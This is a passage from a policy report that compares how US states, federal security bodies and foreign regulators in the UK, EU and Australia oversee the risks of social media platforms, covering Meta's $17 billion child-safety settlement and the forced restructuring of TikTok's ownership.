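Other terms concern what teenagers see. Meta must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a chronological feed of posts from accounts the teenager follows. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

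Meta's lawyers said the plan would succeed only if other platforms followed. A teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. In its announcement, Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though their doing so could cost Meta another $5 billion. Google, TikTok and Snap did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states have some leverage over TikTok because 13 of them and the District of Columbia sued it in October 2024.

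### Checking ages

None of these limits works if a 14-year-old can claim to be 20. Within a year, Meta must adopt methods to estimate or verify the age of every user in the participating states. It can license a commercial method or build its own, but either way an accredited outside body must test it every year.

The settlement limits how many teenagers these methods may mistake for adults. A commercial method may misclassify up to 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For a method that Meta builds itself, the limits start at 7% and 14% and fall to 5% and 10% within two years.

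The rules will affect adults too. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat them as a teenager, whatever birthday they entered. It must do the same for anyone its system flags as a possible teenager if they decline a further check.

For younger children, the settlement reverses the incentive COPPA gave platforms not to learn users' ages. Meta must now look for users under 13 and delete their accounts. It has a year to build and test a prototype model to find them and two years to run the model on every account. It must also check a deleted user's friends for other children.

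### Who checks Meta's work

An independent auditor will examine whether Meta has complied. Meta and a committee of the states choose the auditor together, and the public will see summaries of the auditor's reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. The auditor has broad access to company information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The auditor also reviews Meta's plan to fix any serious gap the audit finds.

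This arrangement is better than the FTC's 2012 order, under which Facebook chose its own assessor and the FTC did little with the reports. The states have a say in who the auditor is, and many duties include numbers that an auditor can check, such as the accuracy of an age test, which is easier to judge than the adequacy of a "privacy programme".

Because the settlement is part of a court judgment, the states can ask a judge to enforce it, but families can't. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and under its terms the judgment does not establish a standard of care, so a parent's lawyer cannot use it to prove that Instagram's old design was careless. The judgment also preserves claims by individuals and school districts.

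The judgment bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. According to National Law Review, this term is important because the attorneys general can enforce it without proving a separate violation of consumer law. The term gives the states a power similar to the one the 2012 order gave the FTC.

Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, after pressing lawyers on its details at a hearing (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Her judgment covers the 29 states in the federal case, and the others need their own consent judgments before Meta has to pay them. The agreement took effect the next day. Some features are due by late December 2026 and the main product changes by late February 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

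### Do the states now own the risk?

The states only partly pass the first of the four tests, a legal mandate. Consumer-protection laws let attorneys general act against any kind of deception, but they do not make anyone specifically responsible for teenagers' mental health on social media. The settlement gives the states a more specific role, though only over Meta and for a limited time.

State attorneys general do best at getting information. They obtained the company's internal documents, but only by suing. The auditor will give them a continuing view of that company, but not of YouTube or TikTok.

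The states can also compel Meta to keep its promises. But if Meta launches a feature in 2029 that nobody foresaw in 2026, the states can't write a new rule for it. They would have to persuade Meta to change the feature or bring another case. The FAA, by contrast, grounded a whole type of aircraft within four days of a crash.

Most states elect their attorney general, so voters know whom to blame if their own state fails to enforce the deal. Responsibility for the whole arrangement is less clear because dozens of offices share it, and a weak committee could leave each office waiting for another to act.

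The states therefore have partial responsibility for managing the risks that Facebook and Instagram pose to teenagers. No federal agency has had as much, but the states' role depends on an agreement with the company they are supposed to oversee.

### Too weak, or too intrusive?

Florida thought the settlement was too weak and said it would go to trial. Torrez told Fortune (2026) that it was weaker than what New Mexico had won. New Mexico's two child-safety awards total $942 million for about two million people, roughly ten times as much per resident as the settlement guarantees the settling states. But Meta can still try to overturn New Mexico's awards, while the settling states have a payment schedule.

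*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) points out that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted, and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. This is a fair defence of the states, which traded the chance of a bigger win for certainty, but it does not help the people who had no part in the negotiations.

The parties negotiated in private for more than two years, with lawyers and technical experts, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). About one of the motion's 14 pages explained why the deal was fair, and most of the rest were signatures. The judge had to decide whether the agreement was fair, reasonable and lawful, but not whether two hours was the right limit.

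An agency imposing such rules would normally have to publish a draft and answer public comments, a process that took the FTC years when it revised its COPPA rule. The states moved faster partly because they skipped this step, so teenagers and adults who will have to prove their age had no formal chance to object.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the new tools for families but told Fortune that the age checks would be invasive for all users. She also objected to limiting every child's access regardless of individual needs. EFF (2026) noted that the settlement does not stop attorneys general from seeking users' information for law enforcement. Meta must also tell parents if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms linked to suicide or eating disorders, which could save a life or discourage a frightened child from looking for help.

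Like counts are the clearest example of regulation by lawsuit. A California law would have let parents turn them off in their children's feeds, but the Ninth Circuit blocked that provision in September 2025 as a restriction on speech, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers had also held that Section 230 barred the states from suing over likes. The settlement still requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default. A company may agree to limits that the government could not impose, but Meta agreed to this one during a trial, when it could have faced large penalties if it lost.

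The same Ninth Circuit decision weakens the claim that the states had no alternative to suing. The court refused to block the California law's ban on "addictive feeds" for minors whose parents have not consented. The settlement requires Meta only to offer teenagers a different feed, so on this point the legislature, acting in public, went further than the lawsuit.

The simplest objection is that all this came too late. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but the states did not begin their joint investigation until 2021, the year Frances Haugen released Instagram's internal research. Someone who joined Instagram at 13 when it opened in 2010 will be 29 or 30 when the limits take effect. Marty Jackley, South Dakota's attorney general, blamed the federal government, calling child safety on social media "an issue Washington should have dealt with" in The Dakota Scout's *South Dakota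 enters settlement with Facebook over child targeting*.

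## TikTok and the risk of foreign ownership

State attorneys general have sued TikTok over harm to children, as they have Meta, but federal officials worried mainly about who owned it. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is subject to Chinese laws that require companies to help with government intelligence work. Officials feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' personal data or alter what they watched. National security agencies began examining this risk in 2019, and in January 2026 ByteDance gave up majority ownership of the business that runs TikTok's American security and moderation.

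### The foreign-investment committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for dangers to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other eight members include the Attorney General and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. Congress wrote the committee's review process into law in 1988, when Japanese companies were buying American defence firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). In 2018 Congress extended the reviews to some minority investments, including those in businesses that hold sensitive personal data.

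Companies usually notify the committee voluntarily. A full review has up to three stages:

1. Treasury and a second agency have 45 days to assess the deal, with a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence.
2. If they find a danger, the committee has another 45 days to investigate. It can impose conditions, such as limits on who sees customers' data, and one agency then monitors compliance.
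3. If no conditions would be enough, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

Presidents have blocked only 11 deals. Conditions are more common, and at the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 sets of them.

If a company skips the notification, the committee can still review the deal years later, and the president can order the buyer to sell. ByteDance did not seek clearance in 2017 when it bought Musical.ly, a lip-synching app popular with American teenagers. It merged Musical.ly into TikTok the following year, and the committee sent it a list of questions in 2019. Another Chinese company gave up the dating app Grindr after the committee raised concerns about its users' data.

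The committee could not do the same to Facebook or YouTube because no foreign company had bought them. Even its authority over TikTok depended partly on luck, because there might have been no purchase to review if ByteDance had gained its American audience without buying Musical.ly.

### Two orders in August 2020

On 1 August 2020 the committee concluded that TikTok could not do enough to reduce the danger and referred the purchase to President Trump, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). On 6 August Trump invoked an emergency economic law to ban certain transactions with ByteDance. On 14 August, acting on the committee's referral, he used a separate power to order ByteDance to sell whatever it used to run TikTok in the United States.

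Two federal courts blocked the transaction ban before it took effect. The emergency law lets a president restrict dealings with foreign companies, but it exempts "informational materials" such as films and publications. The judges thought this exemption covered what people post on TikTok.

ByteDance also challenged the order to sell. No court ruled on the challenge, because in February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused the case while the new Biden administration negotiated. The government never enforced the order.

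### The plan officials turned down

TikTok submitted its last draft of a national security agreement in August 2022, after at least 14 meetings or calls. The plan, known as Project Texas, would have put American users' data under a separate US subsidiary, whose senior managers would have needed the government's approval. The software company Oracle would have stored the data and inspected TikTok's source code, including the recommendation system. In some circumstances the government could have ordered TikTok to shut down.

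The agreement sorted data into three classes. ByteDance could have seen "protected" data, such as passwords and unposted videos, only under strict limits. It could still have received anything users made public and some other data, such as encrypted phone numbers.

No federal agency has ever had that much control over Facebook. Officials nevertheless rejected the plan, because ByteDance would still influence TikTok's operations and some data would still reach China. They did not trust the companies to comply and doubted that the government had the resources to check. The doubt about resources was reasonable, since GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) found that the number of such agreements had roughly quadrupled in a decade and that the committee needed to strengthen its compliance checks.

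The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had a clear job, but its member agencies shared responsibility for it, and the agencies involved reportedly disagreed about TikTok. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Rogers, Mccaul Demand Answers from Admin on Tiktok Cfius Security Concerns*, two senior House Republicans cited a press report that the Treasury favoured a deal while the Defense Department and intelligence agencies objected.

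### A law about one company

The United States has restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than 100 years, but no law dealt with a foreign adversary's control of an app, as *House Report 118-417* pointed out. Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to address this, and President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024.

The Act made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. Penalties could reach $5,000 for each user. A sale counted only if the president found that it ended Chinese control and ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025) assigns enforcement to its National Security Division.

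TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It concluded that Congress had not singled out speech for its content, because the Act concerned who controlled TikTok and the company could not have avoided it by showing different videos. The government therefore had to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

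Keeping the data of 170 million Americans from China met the first requirement. If users share their contact list, for example, TikTok can read the names, photos and notes in it, including those of people who have never used the app. The Act met the second requirement because it let TikTok continue under a new owner. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules, but this test did not require the government to choose the mildest measure that might work.

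The government's other aim, to stop China from secretly manipulating the feed, was harder to separate from speech. The Court avoided ruling on that aim by finding that Congress would have passed the Act because of its concerns about data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad the Court had avoided it, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'". A month earlier, the D.C. Circuit had accepted both aims and thought the Act would survive even the strictest constitutional test.

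### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline as the deadline arrived and came back almost at once (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). Trump had tried to ban it in 2020 but now wanted to save it. On his first day back in office he told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and he extended the pause four times. The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Trump's last extension ran to 23 January 2026, a year and four days after the deadline.

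The pause gave ByteDance time to arrange a sale, which the company had said it could not do in 270 days. It also avoided cutting off an app that a large part of the country used. But Congress had set the deadline, and the president ignored it without any obvious consequences.

On paper, the government came closer to owning this risk than any other risk from social media. It had a specific mandate, years of access to TikTok's plans, and the power to force a sale. It did worst on the fourth test, because the official with the final say chose not to act and nobody held him accountable.

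### Who controls the algorithm?

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an investor backed by an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund) each own 15% of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary. ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026).

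| Body | Its part in the new arrangement |
|---|---|
| The joint venture | Retrains and tests the algorithm on American users' data, and decides what to remove |
| Oracle | Hosts the algorithm in its US cloud |
| ByteDance | Apparently owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture |
| The president | Decided that the sale satisfied the Act |
| Justice Department | Enforces the Act |
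| House Select Committee on China | Questions the company, but cannot regulate it |

The joint venture is therefore the first place to go with a complaint about what TikTok recommends, but it may not control everything that shapes the feed. *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) warns that the licence, whose terms are not public, might forbid the venture to remove controls that ByteDance built to satisfy Chinese censors. Even if the venture is free to change anything, a bias in the original system could survive retraining. MacCarthy and Schonander want the venture to publish the licence and let independent researchers test the feed.

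The licence may also conflict with the Act, which bars cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, has argued that a licensing deal would be illegal if it left ByteDance in control. Yet when Trump backed the proposed sale in September 2025, Moolenaar called it "an important step" and asked for a briefing, according to the Associated Press's *Rep. John Moolenaar, chair of China panel, demands urgent briefing* (2025).

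Moolenaar is still waiting for public answers. The venture agreed to send its security chief, Will Farrell, to a roundtable on 15 September 2026, then withdrew in late August. It said it could not discuss child safety after Meta's settlement with the states, although the committee had planned to ask about China. Moolenaar told Bloomberg he did not know whether the venture or ByteDance had decided to withdraw (Levine, 2026, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*). Farrell is now due to appear on 15 December, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *TikTok participera à une réunion de la Chambre des représentants américaine*.

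### How good was the evidence?

Mike Masnick of Techdirt calls the affair a "moral panic". He points out that Americans still use the same app, that ByteDance still owns part of the business, and that the officials who once called TikTok a danger seem to have lost interest. In July 2026, government lawyers decided that federal employees could have TikTok on official phones again, despite a 2022 law against that.

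The public evidence of harm was thin. The government acknowledged to the D.C. Circuit that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, though it said ByteDance had censored content in other countries at China's request. TikTok also argued that China had better ways to get Americans' data. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might use TikTok to get that data, without requiring proof that it had already done so. The Court did not rely on the government's classified evidence.

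In the one well-documented abuse, ByteDance employees obtained journalists' TikTok data while trying to find out who was leaking to them. ByteDance admitted this in December 2022. The incident proved that people at ByteDance could misuse Americans' data, but there is no public sign that the Chinese government was involved. It was still reasonable to worry about what China could do in a future crisis, because waiting for proof might mean acting too late. That worry supports a law, but it gives less support to a sale that leaves ByteDance's software at the centre of the app.

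According to Fortune (2026), the joint venture largely follows Project Texas, the plan that officials had rejected, and the main difference is who owns it. That makes the sale look even odder. The change in ownership does matter, because ByteDance no longer has a majority and the venture's managers have less reason to do what it wants. But in 2022 officials also doubted that they could check TikTok's code and data flows, and new shareholders do not make either easier to inspect.

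### Why TikTok was treated differently

One explanation is that security agencies already have mandates to deal with foreign adversaries. The committee could question ByteDance in 2019 without a new law, and it needed much less evidence than the FTC needs to call a practice unfair. A president can block a purchase on credible evidence that the buyer "might" threaten national security.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Russia was also an adversary when its operatives used Facebook in 2016, and the FBI's authority to investigate them gave it no power over the platform. The security agencies' existing powers did not settle the TikTok case either. The emergency ban failed in court, the order to sell went unenforced, and Congress had to write a new law.

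The other explanation is that the government can regulate ownership with less conflict over speech. Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda, so a law against pro-Chinese videos would almost certainly have failed. Regulating who owned the company avoided that problem, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Supreme Court had treated a limit on corporate control as a direct limit on expression.

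This better explains why the Act survived, while the existing mandates explain why anyone was working on TikTok in 2019. It also shows that little of the method would carry over to American platforms. A sale can remove a danger that comes from the owner, but selling Instagram would not stop a 14-year-old from staying up to scroll through it.

The risk from data collection extends beyond TikTok, because its American rivals collect much of the same information. The Supreme Court stressed that its ruling on the TikTok law was narrow and that a law aimed at any other company would need its own analysis. Still, its reasoning suggests that Congress could limit data collection without regulating speech. In the same package as the TikTok law, Congress restricted data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries and put the FTC in charge of enforcement, but it did not limit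 what Facebook or YouTube may collect for their own use.

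## Proposals for a single regulator and countries that have one

Since 2020, former officials and senators have proposed a new federal agency that would oversee American platforms much as the FAA oversees aviation. Congress has not voted on any of their plans. Britain, the European Union and Australia have each given the job to a regulator, and those regulators' first results give some idea of what a US agency could do.

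### Three American designs

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, and two other former officials wrote one of the first detailed plans for a single regulator. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020) proposed a Digital Platform Agency to enforce two duties that judges had developed over centuries. The duty of care requires a company to look for the harm its product may do and reduce it. In 1916 a New York court used it to hold Buick responsible for a defective wooden wheel that another firm had made. The duty to deal requires a business that people cannot avoid, such as the only ferry across a river, to serve everyone.

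Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced a similar bill in May 2022 and, with Peter Welch of Vermont, a revised one a year later. In *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, Bennet and Welch (2024) argued that the FTC and the Justice Department lacked expert staff, had to watch the whole economy and acted only after problems arose.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a third plan in July 2023. KTVZ's *Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham want a new agency to regulate tech* called it the first bipartisan bill of its kind. Tech Policy Press' *Senators propose a licensing agency for AI and other digital things* described its licensing office as the main new idea in the 158-page bill. The Clinton White House had wanted to avoid licences for internet companies.

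| | Wheeler plan (2020) | Bennet-Welch bill (2023) | Warren-Graham bill (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Codes of conduct that industry and public members draft together | Rules on matters such as audits, risk assessments and design for children | Licences for dominant platforms |
| How it would compel change | Makes the codes binding, or writes its own rules | Orders, and penalties of up to 15% of a platform's annual global revenue | Could take away a repeat offender's licence |
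| Place of the FTC | Keeps its work on antitrust and deception | Must consult the new commission | Enforces the law alongside the new commission |

The Bennet-Welch bill proposed a commission that would have come close to owning the risks of social media platforms. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text as *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023). The commission could have obtained "full and complete information" from platforms, and its budget would have risen to $500 million a year, well above what the whole FTC had in 2019. The bill's findings mention addiction among minors, disinformation and radicalisation.

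But much of the mandate was optional. The commission had 180 days to decide whether to require public risk assessments, audits and access for researchers, and could have rejected all three. Its firmest instructions were to write a design code for children and start work on standards for checking users' ages.

Wheeler's proposed agency might have been responsible for even fewer of social media's risks. The examples of what it would do concern competition and data, such as making platforms work with rival services. The plan was mainly meant to address monopoly, though its duty of care could in principle have covered Instagram's effect on teenagers.

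### Where the plans stopped

Bennet's first bill never got past the Senate Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk, and AGORA lists his second as defunct. The Warren-Graham bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action. Wheeler's plan was a Harvard discussion paper, so it needed someone in Congress to take it up, as Bennet partly did.

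Because no committee voted on these bills, there is no official account of why they failed. The most likely reason is that the parties disagreed about speech. According to CSIS, they finally split over the issue in 2021, when Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump and false claims about vaccines were spreading. Warren and Graham could agree that an agency should exist, but they would have had trouble finding 60 senators who agreed on what it should do. Senators who wanted to act could also support a narrower bill, the Kids Online Safety Act.

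### Who would control the feed?

The most serious objection is that an agency with power over platforms would have power over what people say on them. The Blaze's *Democrats seek to create new federal agency that would regulate speech* warned that Joe Biden's appointees could label Elon Musk's Twitter "systemically important" and then impose rules on it.

Democrats also have reason to worry. Bennet's bill allowed no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party, but after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the FTC, a president could probably fire the other two. A Democrat who liked the bill in 2023 might not want Trump's appointees running the agency.

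The First Amendment would limit the damage, as the Supreme Court showed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing posts for the views they expressed, and Florida had restricted their power to ban political candidates. NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Meta and Google, challenged both laws. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. But a majority said Texas probably could not apply its law to Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. They reasoned that a government may not change a private company's selection of speech to reach a balance it prefers.

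A federal commission would face the same limit. Bennet's bill contemplated rules to keep recommendation systems free of "harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias". A rule against harmful bias in a news feed closely resembles what Texas tried to do.

Even requiring companies to assess risks can raise a free speech problem. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of a California law that made companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material online. The judges thought it effectively turned the companies into censors for the state. The British and European systems both rely on such assessments, so Congress could not simply copy them.

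### Capture and overlap

An agency that depends on an industry for its knowledge may come to see problems the way the industry does. Wheeler's plan gave companies half the seats on the council that would draft the codes. Bennet's bill gave them six of 18 seats and barred the other members from having a financial interest in online services. It still reserved at least three seats for the largest platforms or their associations.

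Wheeler knew the weakness of industry codes firsthand because he had once run the mobile phone industry's trade association. Wheeler and colleagues admit that when phone companies negotiated a consumer code, the need for consensus gave each company a veto. They also describe how American electricity companies followed voluntary reliability policies until a blackout hit the Northeast in 2003. Congress made the standards mandatory two years later. Wheeler proposed letting the agency overrule the council or write a rule without it, which helps only if the agency is willing to oppose the industry.

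The objection about overlap is weaker but has some merit. Bennet's bill would have added a commission without replacing anyone, so a platform could have faced the commission, the FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs over the same conduct. The bill dealt with this mainly by requiring agencies to consult one another. GAO's reports on extremism and child exploitation suggest that such arrangements work badly when no one is in charge. But the commission would have been one agency whose only job was platforms.

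### The companies ask for rules

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *The Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. A year later Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, wrote that the industry had not convincingly shown it could regulate itself. Facebook later ran advertisements calling for updated internet regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that he supported a new agency for AI. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reported that his support gave Bennet's idea some momentum.

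Critics doubted that the companies really wanted regulation. Large platforms can afford compliance departments that a start-up can't, so detailed rules may protect them from competition. A company that asks for regulation early also gets to suggest what the rules should be. When Facebook published its ideas on content rules in February 2020, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for digital policy, dismissed them as insufficient the same day.

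Wheeler and colleagues also complained that companies said detailed rules would stifle innovation, and then said broad standards would leave them uncertain. Together, these objections rule out both kinds of regulation.

The specific laws a company supports are more informative than its general calls for regulation. Meta has campaigned for laws that would make Apple and Google check ages in their app stores, which would put much of the work on other firms. When the Senate was considering the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, Snap, Microsoft and X endorsed it, but Meta did not. Zuckerberg may sincerely have wanted one national rulebook in 2019, since the alternative was a different law in every state, but that does not mean he wanted a regulator with the power to see Instagram's research.

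### Britain's rule about testing first

Three foreign regulators have more of that power than any American agency.

| Regulator | What platforms must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission | Assess and reduce wider risks each year, if they are very large | 6% of worldwide turnover |
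| eSafety Commissioner (Australia) | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s holding accounts | A$109.2 million |

Ofcom already regulated broadcasting and telephones when the Online Safety Act 2023 made it the UK's online safety regulator. The first duties took effect in March 2025. They apply to more than 100,000 companies, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*.

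A company must update its risk assessment before it makes any significant change to its service. In May 2026 Meta launched Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing content that disappears after someone views it. On 6 October Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and the risks to children before launching the feature. Meta told LBC, a British radio station, that it had analysed the risks and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch (LBC's *Ofcom opens investigation into Meta over potential failure to comply*).

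Ofcom does not have to prove that Instants hurt anyone, whereas the FTC would normally need to show a broken promise or a substantial injury before it could act on a new feature.

Ofcom's record on penalties is less impressive. Oliver Griffiths, who leads its online safety work, reported in a letter to a House of Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*, 2026) that it had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, or about 2% of that amount. Griffiths explained that much of the early enforcement had targeted small, risky services, most of them overseas. Some had arranged their companies to avoid collection.

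However, collecting money is not the main purpose of the fines. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, said that nine of the 11 had introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or had left the UK, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*. She told MPs the number was eight. Most major pornography sites now check ages or restrict British visitors, Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms* (2026) reported. Four providers that Ofcom fined a combined £875,000 all blocked UK users, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*. Blocking a site protects most British children from it, although people can get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location.

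The American forum 4chan, which Ofcom fined £520,000, sued the regulator in the United States for violating its users' free speech. A US judge rejected the suit in September 2026, but the ruling does not mean an American court would help Ofcom collect the fine.

Ofcom also cannot act as fast as the FAA. It has to ask a court to cut off a service or its income, and Griffiths told the Lords that this process is not particularly fast. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim steps itself. His letter is a small example of the fourth test of ownership, because a named official had to explain to legislators why the fines were unpaid.

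### Europe's cycle of reports and audits

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission enforces them. They work as an annual cycle:

1. The platform assesses the risks its service creates, including risks to elections, children and mental health.
2. It takes measures to reduce them.
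3. An independent auditor checks whether it has met its duties, and the platform publishes a version of the results.
4. The Commission reads the reports, demands more information if it wants to, and can open a case.
5. If it finds a breach, the company can reply or offer changes. The Commission then accepts the changes or issues a decision, which may include a fine.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, a weakness that Facebook's 2012 order shared and Meta's settlement with the American states partly avoids.

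The European Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases by early December 2026 but had fined only three companies, according to a German report, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two of them, Temu and AliExpress, are online shops. The only social media company was X, fined €120 million in December 2025. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

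In October 2025 the European Commission found provisionally that Meta had made it too hard to report illegal content. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta has now promised to cut the process from between 11 and 20 clicks to two, and has four months to do it. Meta will also drop a warning advising people to consult a lawyer before submitting a report. The improvement is modest and took more than a year, but it is hard to think of a US agency that could have demanded it.

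The larger cases take longer. The Commission opened one about Instagram's and Facebook's effects on children in May 2024. It issued preliminary findings on addictive design in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026) but has not made a final decision. American states sued Meta over similar features seven months before the Commission opened its case, and they already have a settlement worth many times the €870 million in DSA fines the Commission has imposed so far.

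Europe had a regulator, the European Commission, that could open a case against a platform over elections. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a huge disinformation campaign on TikTok. The Commission began formal proceedings the same month (Dumitrescu, in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*). Two years later it has not fined TikTok over the affair.

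### A right to see the data

The DSA also gives researchers a legal right, which American researchers lack, to request a platform's internal data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in Ireland, where many of the companies have their European headquarters. The regulator checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe and is studying a risk the law covers. If it approves the request, the platform must hand over the data or show why it can't. This procedure has operated only since late October 2025, so researchers have had little time to produce findings with it.

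An older part of the law requires platforms to let researchers use data that is already public. X was fined partly for failing to do so. The Commission has also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made such access too burdensome.

In the United States, access to platform data has depended on what each company allowed. CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and academics see which public posts were spreading fastest. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election, although members of Congress had asked it to wait. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academic and nonprofit researchers who apply, but not to most news organisations.

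Meta treated Europe differently. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against Meta, partly over its plan to close CrowdTangle. Meta then added 27 public CrowdTangle displays, one for each EU country, for the European elections that June. It switched them off when it closed the tool, so the right was of some use, but less than it had seemed.

An earlier dispute shows how little leverage American researchers had. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements, and suggested that its FTC consent order required this. The FTC publicly told Zuckerberg that the order did not, but it had no power to restore the researchers' access. Senators from both parties proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would guarantee access for approved researchers, but Congress has not passed it.

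### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The law does not punish children or parents. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, enforces it and answers to Parliament through the communications minister.

eSafety (2026) announced in January that platforms had restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The total passed 5 million by June, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026).

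The results of a survey, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), were much less impressive. Researchers questioned families before the ban and again three months after it began. Among the 803 children aged 10 to 15 in the main analysis, the share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reported that half of those who still had accounts said no platform had asked their age.

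Australia has roughly two million children of those ages, so a fall of ten percentage points would be about 200,000 children. Most of the millions of accounts must therefore have been duplicate, dormant, or soon replaced. A regulator that relied on the companies' counts would have badly overestimated its success.

The share of children who used social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. This is a slightly unfair test because it includes children who watch without an account, which the law permits. But most of the children used social media as often as before, and their parents had become less aware of it, according to FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026).

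The government responded by doubling the maximum penalty and letting the regulator, eSafety, demand internal documents. Stanciuc (2026) said in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* that these would include board minutes and emails. The commissioner can also summon current and former employees. On 19 October the minister, Anika Wells, said she expected court action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*.

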